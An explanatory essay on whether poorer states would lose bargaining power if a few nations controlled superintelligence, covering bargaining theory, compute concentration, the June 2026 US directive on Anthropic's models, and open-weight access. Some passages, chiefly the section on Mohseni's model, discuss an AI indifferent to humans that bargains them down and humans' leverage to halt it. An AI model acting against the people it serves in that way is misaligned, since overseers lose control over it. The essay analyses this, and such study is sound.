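# Loss of poorer states' bargaining power if a few nations control superintelligence

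## The argument and what bargaining power means

Poorer countries can win concessions from richer ones partly because the richer ones need their workers, minerals, customers, votes in international bodies, and help in stopping epidemics. Superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might remove much of that need, because its owners could have machines do the work. Everyone else would want access to the machines, so poorer countries would depend on a handful of governments and companies that had little need of them. If so, poorer countries have a reason to support an international ban on building superintelligence while they still have some influence.

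The argument combines three fears. The first is that a country will fall behind, for example if its income doubles while that of the United States grows a hundredfold. The second is that it will become worse off than it is today. The third is that it will lose control over its own affairs, which may happen even as living standards rise if its health ministry, banks and army all run on a service that a foreign supplier can switch off. These can happen separately, so evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

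### Superintelligence, poorer states and middle powers

Definitions of superintelligence differ in their details. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, describe a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defines it by performance that greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually every economically relevant domain. A broad definition, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is enough for discussing bargaining power. Genewein and colleagues stress that even AI far beyond human level would not necessarily be able to cure ageing or reshape matter at will, and it would still need electricity, metals, land and machines to act through. The argument also assumes that superintelligence obeys whoever owns it. Many researchers doubt that it would, but the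 assumption isolates the problem of what the owners would do to everyone else with a machine that worked as intended.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a producer state is a state whose firms build such models. In 2026 the only producer states are the United States and China. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) identified frontier models using a threshold from a Californian law, 10^26 computing operations in training. Estimates available at the end of July 2026 put the models of Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below that threshold.

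Poorer states, such as Malawi, are the low- and middle-income countries that build no frontier models. Middle powers build none either, but they are richer or militarily stronger and hold assets that the producers want. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Schwab and colleagues note that scholars dispute the term "middle power", and they use it more broadly. They include any jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy the models, through its market, regional influence or regulation. Their definition covers Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions in the study. Both are poorer states by income, though a large market with an active regulator is itself a kind of asset, which Malawi lacks.

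What happens to a poor state can also differ from what happens to its people. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) predicts that in the Global South (loosely, the world's poorer regions), advanced AI will exclude individuals and classes more than whole nations. Elites with capital and foreign connections would stay inside the AI-run economy. Informal workers and small producers would drop out because their transactions leave no records that an automated credit or insurance system can check. A government might therefore negotiate an excellent deal without any of the benefit reaching its citizens. People in a state with no leverage may still gain a great deal from a cheap vaccine designed by somebody else's AI.

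### The five premises

The full argument needs five premises. In premise 2, "leverage" means anything a party can do or withhold that would leave the other side worse off.

1. A few states or firms will control superintelligence and will be able to exclude others from it.
2. Labour, natural resources and votes will lose most of their value as leverage over those controllers.
3. Poorer countries will get access on terms that the controllers set and can change.
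4. This arrangement will be permanent.
5. Poorer countries would do better under an enforced international ban on building superintelligence, one that left existing AI in use.

Parts of this argument predate the current generation of models. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for a Canadian think tank, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argued that automation would erode the cheap-labour advantage behind export-led development. They argued that this would make countries with already limited bargaining power more dependent on rich ones, both economically and politically. Lechuga López and Lara go further in the worst of the futures they sketch, where an AI economy might not need people to exploit, as colonial economies did. Labour would become unnecessary, markets would become marginal, and political leverage would collapse, leaving land and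 minerals as almost the only things outsiders still wanted. They think the most likely outcome, though, is a future like the present but with greater inequality.

The argument that poorer states would lose their bargaining power permanently comes from writing about great-power rivalry. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain why a country that gained this advantage would be unlikely to share it. Before anyone knows who will win, the United States and China might agree to share because each prefers a guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that incentive. This is a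 commitment problem, in which a promise isn't credible because the country making it will later be strong enough to break it without penalty. Poorer states are in an even weaker position, because a country with no chance of winning can't offer others a share of the gains in exchange for a share of theirs, as the United States and China could at least offer each other.

The premises support different fears. The fear of falling behind requires little more than premise 1. The fear of becoming worse off by losing trade also requires premise 2, and it applies only to countries that now sell something to the nations that would control superintelligence. The fear of losing control depends mostly on premise 3. Premise 5 does not follow from the other four, even if all four are true, because a ban would also give up whatever superintelligence might have done for the poor.

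### Outside options

Premise 2 is about bargaining power, the ability to obtain good terms. In the standard economic account, this power depends on how much each side would lose if they made no deal, so the analysis starts with each side's outside option, which is what it would get without a deal.

Suppose that a rich state and a poor state can produce 100 together. Alone, the rich one gets 20 and the poor one 10. Cooperation therefore creates a gain of 70. If they split it equally, each adds 35 to what it could get alone (its outside option), so the rich state gets 55 and the poor state 45. Now suppose the rich state acquires machines that let it make 90 alone. The two can still produce 100 together, but they would also produce 100 separately, so cooperation no longer creates a gain to split. The poor state's share falls from 45 to 10, even though it is as productive as before and nobody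 has robbed it or broken a treaty.

Economic growth can leave the poor state worse off. If joint output rises tenfold to 1,000 and the rich state's outside option rises to 980, while the poor state's is 10, a deal adds only 10 to what the two would have without it. The poor state gets 5 of that gain and ends with 15, two-thirds less than it had before the growth.

If S is joint output and R and P are the outside options of the rich and the poor state, the poor state receives P + (S − R − P)/2, which simplifies to (P + S − R)/2. This is the average of P, what the poor state can make by itself, and S − R, what its participation adds to what the rich state could make alone. These two amounts are 10 and 80 at the outset, and 10 and 20 in the boom.

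| | Joint output | Rich state alone | Poor state alone | Gain to split | Rich state gets | Poor state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| Rich state nearly self-sufficient | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Boom, poor state adds 20 | 1,000 | 980 | 10 | 10 | 985 | 15 |
| Boom, poor state adds 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 90 | 945 | 55 |

The last row is a problem for the argument. The poor state has fallen far behind, and its participation accounts for a tenth of joint output, down from four-fifths, yet it gets 55, more than it started with. Its income depends on the absolute size of what it adds, not on its share of the world economy. A vastly richer world might well pay more for the one input it still lacks than the present world pays for several. Premise 2 therefore has to mean that poorer countries' contributions will become worth less to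 the controllers in absolute terms, which is a stronger claim than that they will become small relative to the world economy.

The even split is an assumption too. It comes from a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Later versions give more weight to the gains of the side that is more patient or better able to commit itself, so a government that must refinance its debt within days would tend to get a smaller share. If the poor state could secure only a fifth of the gain, it would have 24 at the starting point instead of 45, and so less to lose.

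The example also leaves out the sale of AI itself. Suppose the rich state makes 980 alone and needs nothing that the poor state produces, but could raise the poor state's output from 10 to 110 by granting it access to its AI, at no cost to itself. Joint output is then 1,090, a gain of 100. With an even split, the poor state pays 50 for access and keeps 60, so it comes out ahead even though it has lost everything it used to bargain with. A seller that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would take almost the whole 100 and leave the poor state with little more than 10. The outcome therefore depends heavily on premise 3 and on whether poorer countries can turn to a second seller.

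The poor state's outside option could also rise above 10. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, a figure they consider conservative. If that continued, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. Poorer countries could then run something like today's best AI themselves, regardless of who owned the superintelligence, provided they could get the models and the hardware. If this raised the poor state's solo output to 50, it would be better off without a deal than it was at the starting point. Genewein and colleagues make an exception for contests, such as cyber-defence, in which only the newest models are good enough. An old model that teaches algebra well can be useless against an attacker with a new one, so cheap AI does more to relieve the fear of poverty than the fear of losing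 control.

### Dependence as a source of power

Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade gives power to the side that could more easily do without it. His main example was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. Germany bought so much of its small neighbours' exports that they could not easily have replaced it as a buyer, while each of them was a minor supplier to Germany. A threat to stop trading was therefore far more serious for them than for Germany. Hirschman thought ordinary trade between big and small countries, or rich and poor ones, could create this kind of power even if nobody intended it.

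The sociologist Emerson (1962) gave this idea its most general form in *Power-Dependence Relations*, which defines A's power over B as equal to B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A can provide, and shrinks with B's chances of getting it elsewhere. Power in this sense belongs to a relation rather than to a single actor, so "X has power" is incomplete without saying over whom. Superintelligence would make poorer countries more dependent on the countries that control it, since they would want access badly and have few other sources. It would also reduce the controllers' dependence on poorer countries, from which they would want less, and machines could supply much of what they still wanted.

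Emerson also identified four ways a lopsided relationship can move back towards balance, which serve fairly well as a list of what poorer countries might try. The weaker side can learn to want less of what the stronger side provides, or find it elsewhere. It can try to make itself more valued, for instance by conferring status. Or it can join with others to deny the stronger side its alternatives, as a union or cartel does. A country with nothing to sell can still do without or find another supplier, but a cartel would not help if machines replaced what all its members sell, because it would control nothing that anyone wants.

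*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes sensitivity, the harm that a change abroad does before a country has altered its policies, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after the country has adjusted as best it can. If a country's tax office runs on a foreign AI model and the supplier cuts it off, the disruption over the next few weeks is a measure of the country's sensitivity. Its vulnerability is small if the office can then move to a model that anyone may download and run, and large if no substitute comes close. The distinction also applies to producer states. One of them might suffer badly for six months after losing some import but hardly notice the loss after three years, once its AI had designed a replacement. The country supplying that import has real leverage until then, but using it gives the producer state a strong reason to develop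 the replacement sooner.

Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, disputes that lopsided dependence brings political power. Applying bargaining theory to Hirschman and to Keohane and Nye, Wagner argues that a step is missing. If the stronger side has already secured as much of the gains from trade as it can, it has no bargaining advantage left and must give back some of those gains to get a political concession. That exchange makes sense only if the concession is worth more to the stronger side than the weaker side loses by making it, which does not depend on how lopsided the trade is or in whose favour.

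Go back to the poor state that gets 15 in the boom. The rich state would like a naval base on its coast, worth 8 to the rich state, and the poor state's government puts the cost of hosting it at 3. Any payment between 3 and 8 leaves both governments better off. If the government put the cost at 12, no such payment would exist, however dependent the country was. Germany did in fact pay above world prices for eastern European exports, which looks very much like buying influence, although Hirschman denied that such subsidies were necessary. (Hirschman later came to think that the book had overrated the effect of trade on influence, for reasons other than Wagner's.)

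This objection weakens the fear of coercion more than the fear of losing control. A stronger party can use its advantage to get money or obedience, and a poor country's money may be worth almost nothing to the owner of a superintelligence. The owner would more likely want bases, votes, data and mining rights. On Wagner's account, the poor government would sell these at a price it accepted, but it would still be giving them up, and the people who live beside a base might never receive any of the payment. The model also assumes that each side knows all it needs to know about the other, which would be far from true for a government negotiating against a superintelligence.

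### Human leverage over AI and poor states' leverage over rich ones

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a formal model of the loss of leverage, though its two parties are humanity and AI. Mohseni asks when an AI that cared nothing for people would still leave them as well off as they were before it existed. In the model, the two sides divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so people no longer need the whole stock to match their old standard of living. In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, if productivity rises fourfold, a quarter of the stock is enough.

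In the model, humans' leverage comes from the AI's dependence on what they supply and from the losses they can inflict on it if bargaining fails. Mohseni measures both as fractions of what the AI could produce at full strength. A deal that the AI would accept can leave people as well off as before only if these fractions add up to more than the share of resources that people need. If people need a quarter, for example, such a deal is possible when the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without human cooperation. If it would lose only 10 per cent, people would also have to be able to destroy more than another 15 per cent.

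Raw capability cancels out of the dependence condition, because a more capable AI gains proportionately more both from human help and from acting alone. Capability still matters because a more capable AI probably needs people less, and because a given amount of damage is a smaller fraction of a larger output. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that both sources of leverage decline in this way.

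In the model, a party can get less when bargaining fails than it would have had if the other party had never existed. For example, the rich state that can make 90 alone might also be able to cut the poor state's solo output from 10 to 4, by outbidding it for fuel or blocking its payments. The gain from a deal is then 6, and the poor state ends with 7, which is its 4 plus half the gain. Both governments sign willingly and neither uses military force, but the poor state has 3 less than if the two had never met.

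The basic structure also applies to poor states facing rich ones. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the second party to the bargain is the people who control it, and the question is how much they care about everyone else. One result is worse for a poor state than for humanity. When several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its outside option, however great the need. Humanity as a whole is the only supplier of human labour, whereas Honduras has competitors. If ten identical poor states compete to supply a rich one that needs a single partner, the partner gets 10 instead of 45. Conversely, two producer states bidding for one partner could push its income up towards the full 80 that it adds. But they will bid only if they have a use for what it supplies.

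Mohseni also calculates what happens when a small group controls what the AI depends on, such as chips and their supply chain. This group keeps its old standard of living until the AI is almost independent, even if nobody cares about its welfare. The rest of the population needs the AI to care a lot about them much earlier to keep theirs. Among states, the small group would be the better-placed middle powers, and poorer states would belong to the rest.

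Mohseni accepts the objection that an AI able to get everything it wants without touching what humans have could leave them alone, in which case they would be no worse off than before. Poor states, however, would be worse off if rich states merely ignored them, because their present income includes what they gain from dealing with the rich. In the worked example, they have 45 today and would have 10 on their own.

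In other respects poor states are better placed than the humans in the model. There, the AI and humans divide all the resources, so every unit people keep is one the AI loses. States hold territory that other states mostly recognise, so a producer that wants Bolivia's lithium has to buy it or face the consequences of taking it. And much of what a poor state would want from the controllers, such as medical advice or the design of a power grid, is easy to copy, so modest goodwill would be enough for them to share a lot of it. Mohseni's starkest result, that the AI's care for humans must approach perfection as its capability grows, holds only if the AI's goals are insatiable. Governments may have goals like that, especially while two of them are racing each other, but it is far from obvious that they do, and rich countries today give aid to places from which they want very little.

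The humans in Mohseni's account have a further advantage because they can halt the transition to more independent AI. They do so when they foresee that a more independent AI will offer them worse terms. Because the AI cannot commit to sharing the gains, they stop even where both sides could have benefited from continuing. A credible promise would remove the reason to stop, and Mohseni thinks such a promise is most likely to work if the parties make it while humans still have leverage. Poorer states face the same decline in bargaining power, but none of them can stop work in a laboratory in San Francisco or Beijing. They would have to persuade or pressure the governments that can, using whatever leverage their labour, minerals and votes give them now.

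## Whether a few states could shut others out

Premise 1 is that a few states or firms will control superintelligence and will be able to keep it from everyone else. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so the evidence has to come from who builds and runs frontier models, and from what happened when a government tried to withhold two of them.

### Who has the computing power

Training a frontier model and running it for customers both take enormous numbers of specialised chips, whose combined capacity the industry calls compute. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records show fairly well where they end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses such records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing, and reached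 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

These figures leave about 18 per cent of compute for everyone else. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the remainder at only 10 per cent, based on an older count of large computing clusters. Either way, the remainder includes Japan, the Gulf monarchies and all of Europe, so the share of a country like Malawi would round to zero. The models are even more concentrated than compute. All fifty of the top-ranked ones come from the United States and China, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what AI export controls mean for countries without frontier developers.

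Ownership matters as well as location, because a data centre in Johannesburg may belong to a company in Seattle. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

The two producer states, the United States and China, are far from equal. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026. But the United States doesn't control the whole supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026), and it needs Dutch machines to do so. Some middle powers could therefore cut off the producers, at least for a while, but poorer states have no firm that would let them do the same.

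### What it costs to build a rival

The cost of the hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 every year since 2020, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect single runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. A data centre drawing one gigawatt costs almost $40 billion, which is more than Malawi's economy produces in two years.

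A state trying to catch up would also have to keep pace with rapid growth in computing power. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a government that raised its purchases by half every year, which would be very difficult, would still see its share of new capacity fall by almost four-fifths in three years.

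Governments are nevertheless trying to build national AI capacity. CNAS counts 185 state-backed projects, but the ten biggest spenders account for about 90 per cent of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists Ghana, Nepal, Cambodia and Paraguay among the newcomers in the first half of 2026. Their budgets are tiny by frontier standards. One African project in CNAS's index, a shared computing centre at the University of Cape Town, has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million, roughly a thousandth of the price of one frontier cluster.

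National models trained from scratch all lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. A small model can still be useful. According to CNAS, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted a national model to translate confidential documents and got better results than with one of Meta's models.

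Most of these projects also depend on the suppliers that governments hope to escape. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, usually an American one, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre mostly moves a country's dependence from American cloud services to American chips. Cheap electricity, which some poorer countries have, does little to change this. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled trade in computing services among 85 countries for the World Bank and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent, because hardware makes up most of the cost and its price is about the same everywhere. Buyers' doubts about a country's regulation, finance or political alignment can easily outweigh such a difference.

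Many governments can afford the less ambitious aim of having their own AI, though it will not be the newest. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run existing models on its own machines for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt a model to a national language for less than $10 million. Training a model of a given capability also gets cheaper, so one that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026.

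### Hubs and the power to cut others off

Having only a tiny share of the world's compute would matter less if the owners of the rest could be relied on to sell. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why they might not. Hirschman had studied pairs of trading countries, while Farrell and Newman studied networks such as SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. Such networks tend to develop a few large hubs, because everyone gains from joining the hub that others already use.

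A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. When SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European Union sanctions, Iran lost much more than its business with Europe, because banks in most other countries also used SWIFT. A country with many trading partners may thus still depend on one government.

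Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier AI fits this account, although the hub here is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. Both effects are visible. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to detect misuse. A foreign ministry that drafts its negotiating position with the model leaves a copy on someone else's server. The chokepoint effect became visible in June 2026.

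### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The stated reason was a weakness in the models' safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed that the weakness justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it complied. It could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

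A second letter, on 26 June, allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day with tighter safeguards, after being unavailable for eighteen days. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent that time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

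The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export needs a licence. It had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The breadth of this letter was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that it was also the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

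*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) gives the two legal grounds cited in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither was an obvious basis for barring a hospital in Leeds. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued, but Anthropic had complied within hours and court cases take months.

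India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the day before the letter the company had announced a partnership there to train 50,000 employees of Tata Consultancy Services. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* collected the reactions. The investor Mohandas Pai wanted a national AI fund of about $5 billion a year. In 2024 the government had approved $1.25 billion in total for its AI programme. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open models instead, including Chinese ones. Another investor, Hemant Mohapatra, argued that talent and access to compute matter more than capital for building competitive AI.

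Europe had received no exemption either. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. None of these partners was a poorer state.

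This is good evidence that a producer state can cut off the rest of the world, allies included, in an evening, but weaker evidence about how much harm that does. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the episode showed sensitivity more than vulnerability, because businesses had to stop work halfway through but could move to an older Claude model or a competitor's. The order also hit American users, and Washington did not ask foreign governments for anything in return for lifting it. Coercing a single country would require a more selective measure, though the exemptions of 26 June suggest that a list of approved users would be enough.

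### Restricted releases and chip controls

Unlike Fable 5, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations after the directive ended, while Anthropic negotiated wider access with the government, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On 26 June another developer also released new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared the partners' names with officials. Tech Policy Press describes the result as a de facto licensing regime, in which American officials decide whether a model is available to the public, only to approved users, or to nobody.

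I would expect this way of excluding others to matter more than sudden cut-offs.

When a bank loses access to a model in the middle of a working day, the bank and its government complain, but a country that never had the model has no contract to enforce and may not know what it is missing. A developer with something close to superintelligence would have strong safety reasons to limit access to a few users at first, and no poorer state has an obvious claim to be among them.

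Governments can also restrict the chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and the rest, which included most poorer states, faced caps on the computing power they could import. The Trump administration rescinded the scheme that May, before its main obligations took effect, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the legal authority behind it survived.

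Chip controls can be evaded. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get round any single point of control, and cites a grey market that is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Epoch AI also reports that, as of April 2026, American rules generally let Chinese customers use chips in data centres abroad. But smuggling is a much less promising route for Honduras than for China, which has rich buyers and engineers who can put such chips to work.

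### Open-weight models and distillation

The most serious reply to premise 1 is that nobody can switch off an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In late 2026 the best of these are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. How much this lag matters depends on the task. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, one of these models, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results and add that the testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got quite the same performance from them. The gap probably matters much less for teaching or translation.

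Running such a model still takes hardware. At one byte per parameter, one copy of Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, about as much as twenty Nvidia H200 chips have in total. A state that downloads a frontier-sized model no longer depends on the model's owner, but it may still need permission to buy the chips. The need for chips makes the history of encryption a less reassuring precedent. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely given up by 2000 because the software spread anyway, but that software ran on any office computer.

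Access to new open-weight models is also less secure than access to those already downloaded. Beijing could restrict future Chinese models, for example after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. According to Compliance Week, China could control which models leave the country with few additions to its existing rules. In July, 179 founders and companies wrote in protest after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states, while they still can, to store lawfully obtained weights and keep machines that can run them.

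Followers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities for far less than they cost to develop. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source account that the June directive arose partly from fear that a China-linked group would distill Mythos. Distillation requires many of the stronger model's answers. A company that sells to millions of people can hardly prevent it, but one that serves a few dozen approved customers has a much better chance.

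### Rivalry for customers

During the Cold War, poorer states that were refused help by one superpower could sometimes get it from the other. After the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union provided loans and engineers. A second seller of AI would likewise limit what the first could demand.

There are now two sellers, and they are close on one widely used measure. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464 on Arena, a ranking based on people's blind comparisons of two models' answers. These scores are not percentages, although The Next Web (2026) describes the gap as less than three percentage points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage in conversation, and it is weak evidence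 about long or difficult tasks, where the American lead in the network test was much larger.

The United States and China both want foreign customers. According to CNAS, national projects in Egypt, Thailand and Uganda use Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, though Llama, from the American company Meta, remains the most common base for such projects. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in February 2026. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argues that the June directive set back Washington's campaign to sell American AI abroad, and Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that worried countries will probably turn to China. These concerns give an American government some reason not to issue another such directive.

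Satellite navigation is an encouraging precedent for poorer states. The United States could deny others its GPS signal, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Poorer countries paid for none of them, and their citizens' phones can now use all four. But AI differs because every answer uses chip time, whereas a satellite signal costs no more to provide when another phone receives it. China can give away model weights at little cost, but with a tenth of the world's compute, it would struggle to replace American services for everyone who lost them. Customers may also have to choose between the two suppliers. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as one of the conditions for getting American chips.

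### If AI speeds up AI research

These replies all depend on a lag of some months staying tolerable. It might not if the best system does much of the work of building the next one. Suppose a follower trails the leader by six months, and the leader's new model then makes its research four times as fast. Six months later, the leader has done two years' work at the old pace, while the follower has only just reached the level at which the leader sped up. Even if the follower then speeds up just as much and stays six months behind, that gap now amounts to two years of progress at the old pace.

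Weights that a state has already downloaded would be its most dependable form of access, since an old model that diagnoses malaria well would keep doing so. They would do much more to keep the state from becoming worse off than to keep it from falling behind. New open-weight releases would be less dependable, because a developer that published such a model would help its competitors do research faster. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, would fail if the leader kept its best system inside the company, as it might if the system earned more by doing research than as a product. Poorer states, which already can't build their own frontier models, would be even further from doing so.

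The United States and China would remain rivals only if both kept producing AI close to the best available. With 78 per cent of new compute going to the United States, China looks likelier to fall behind, and poorer states would then have only one seller of the best AI and another of something older. Two evenly matched producers might also agree to restrict what they sell. Tech Policy Press urges Washington and Beijing to use their talks on AI to step back from their contest, and there are good safety reasons for such an agreement. But it could still leave a government such as Ghana's unable to use one seller's offer to get better terms from the other.

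The acceleration may be much weaker than fourfold, because researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to run models. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Within a few years they may have to wait for the total supply to grow, and spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. That would slow the leader and give followers time to catch up, which could make a permanent lead less likely. It would help China more than Malawi, which would have to compete with the same laboratories for chips to run any models it had downloaded.

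## Labour as a source of leverage

Most poorer countries get the leverage that premise 2 puts in doubt mainly from their people. A large workforce brings in income but does not necessarily give a country leverage. Bangladesh earns money from every shirt it sews for a foreign retailer, but its leverage over the retailer depends on how quickly factories in Vietnam or Ethiopia could take over the work.

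Companies that want a country's workers may agree to train them, buy from local suppliers or share technology. Rich states with ageing populations want nurses, carers and farm workers, and the workers' home states can ask for visas or easier terms of trade in return. A big, growing population also makes a country an attractive market, and firms will accept poor terms now to be there later. This leverage too depends on the value of labour, because most people can only spend what they earn, and 200 million people whose work earned nothing would be a small market.

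Doing essential work doesn't guarantee good terms. In 2023 some Kenyans who labelled data for training frontier models earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, in a country where the minimum wage was about $1.20, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The developers needed the data labelled, but they could have hired workers in other countries to do it.

### The intelligence curse

Governments that are funded by oil don't need productive taxpayers, and many of them do little for their citizens. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that advanced AI would put every government and large company in a similar position, a problem they called the intelligence curse.

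The argument starts with why powerful organisations look after people. Healthy, educated workers bring in more tax and profit, and citizens can vote a government out or overthrow it. A state that lives on taxes therefore has a selfish reason to build schools, roads and courts. Oil revenue weakens that reason, because a better school doesn't produce more oil. AI that could do every job would weaken it further. The state's money would come from AI companies and the firms that used their products, and teaching a child to read would add nothing to it. An oil state also knows that its oil may run out, and it still needs people to run its ministries and staff its army. AI wouldn't run out, and it could do those jobs as well.

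Oil states vary widely in how much their people benefit, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences largely to whether rulers feared a revolt. Norway, which shares its oil wealth widely, was a stable democracy before it found oil. Drago and Laine think good institutions could also protect people from the intelligence curse, but they doubt that fear of revolt would, because a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have little reason to fear one.

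Much of Drago and Laine's argument about citizens also applies to foreign countries. An American clothing company that relies on factories in Honduras wants decent roads, ports and primary schools there, and the US government has some reason to keep tariffs low and the country stable. If machines in Ohio made the clothes, both would lose interest. Hondurans would also lack the protection that Norwegians had, since they can't vote in American elections.

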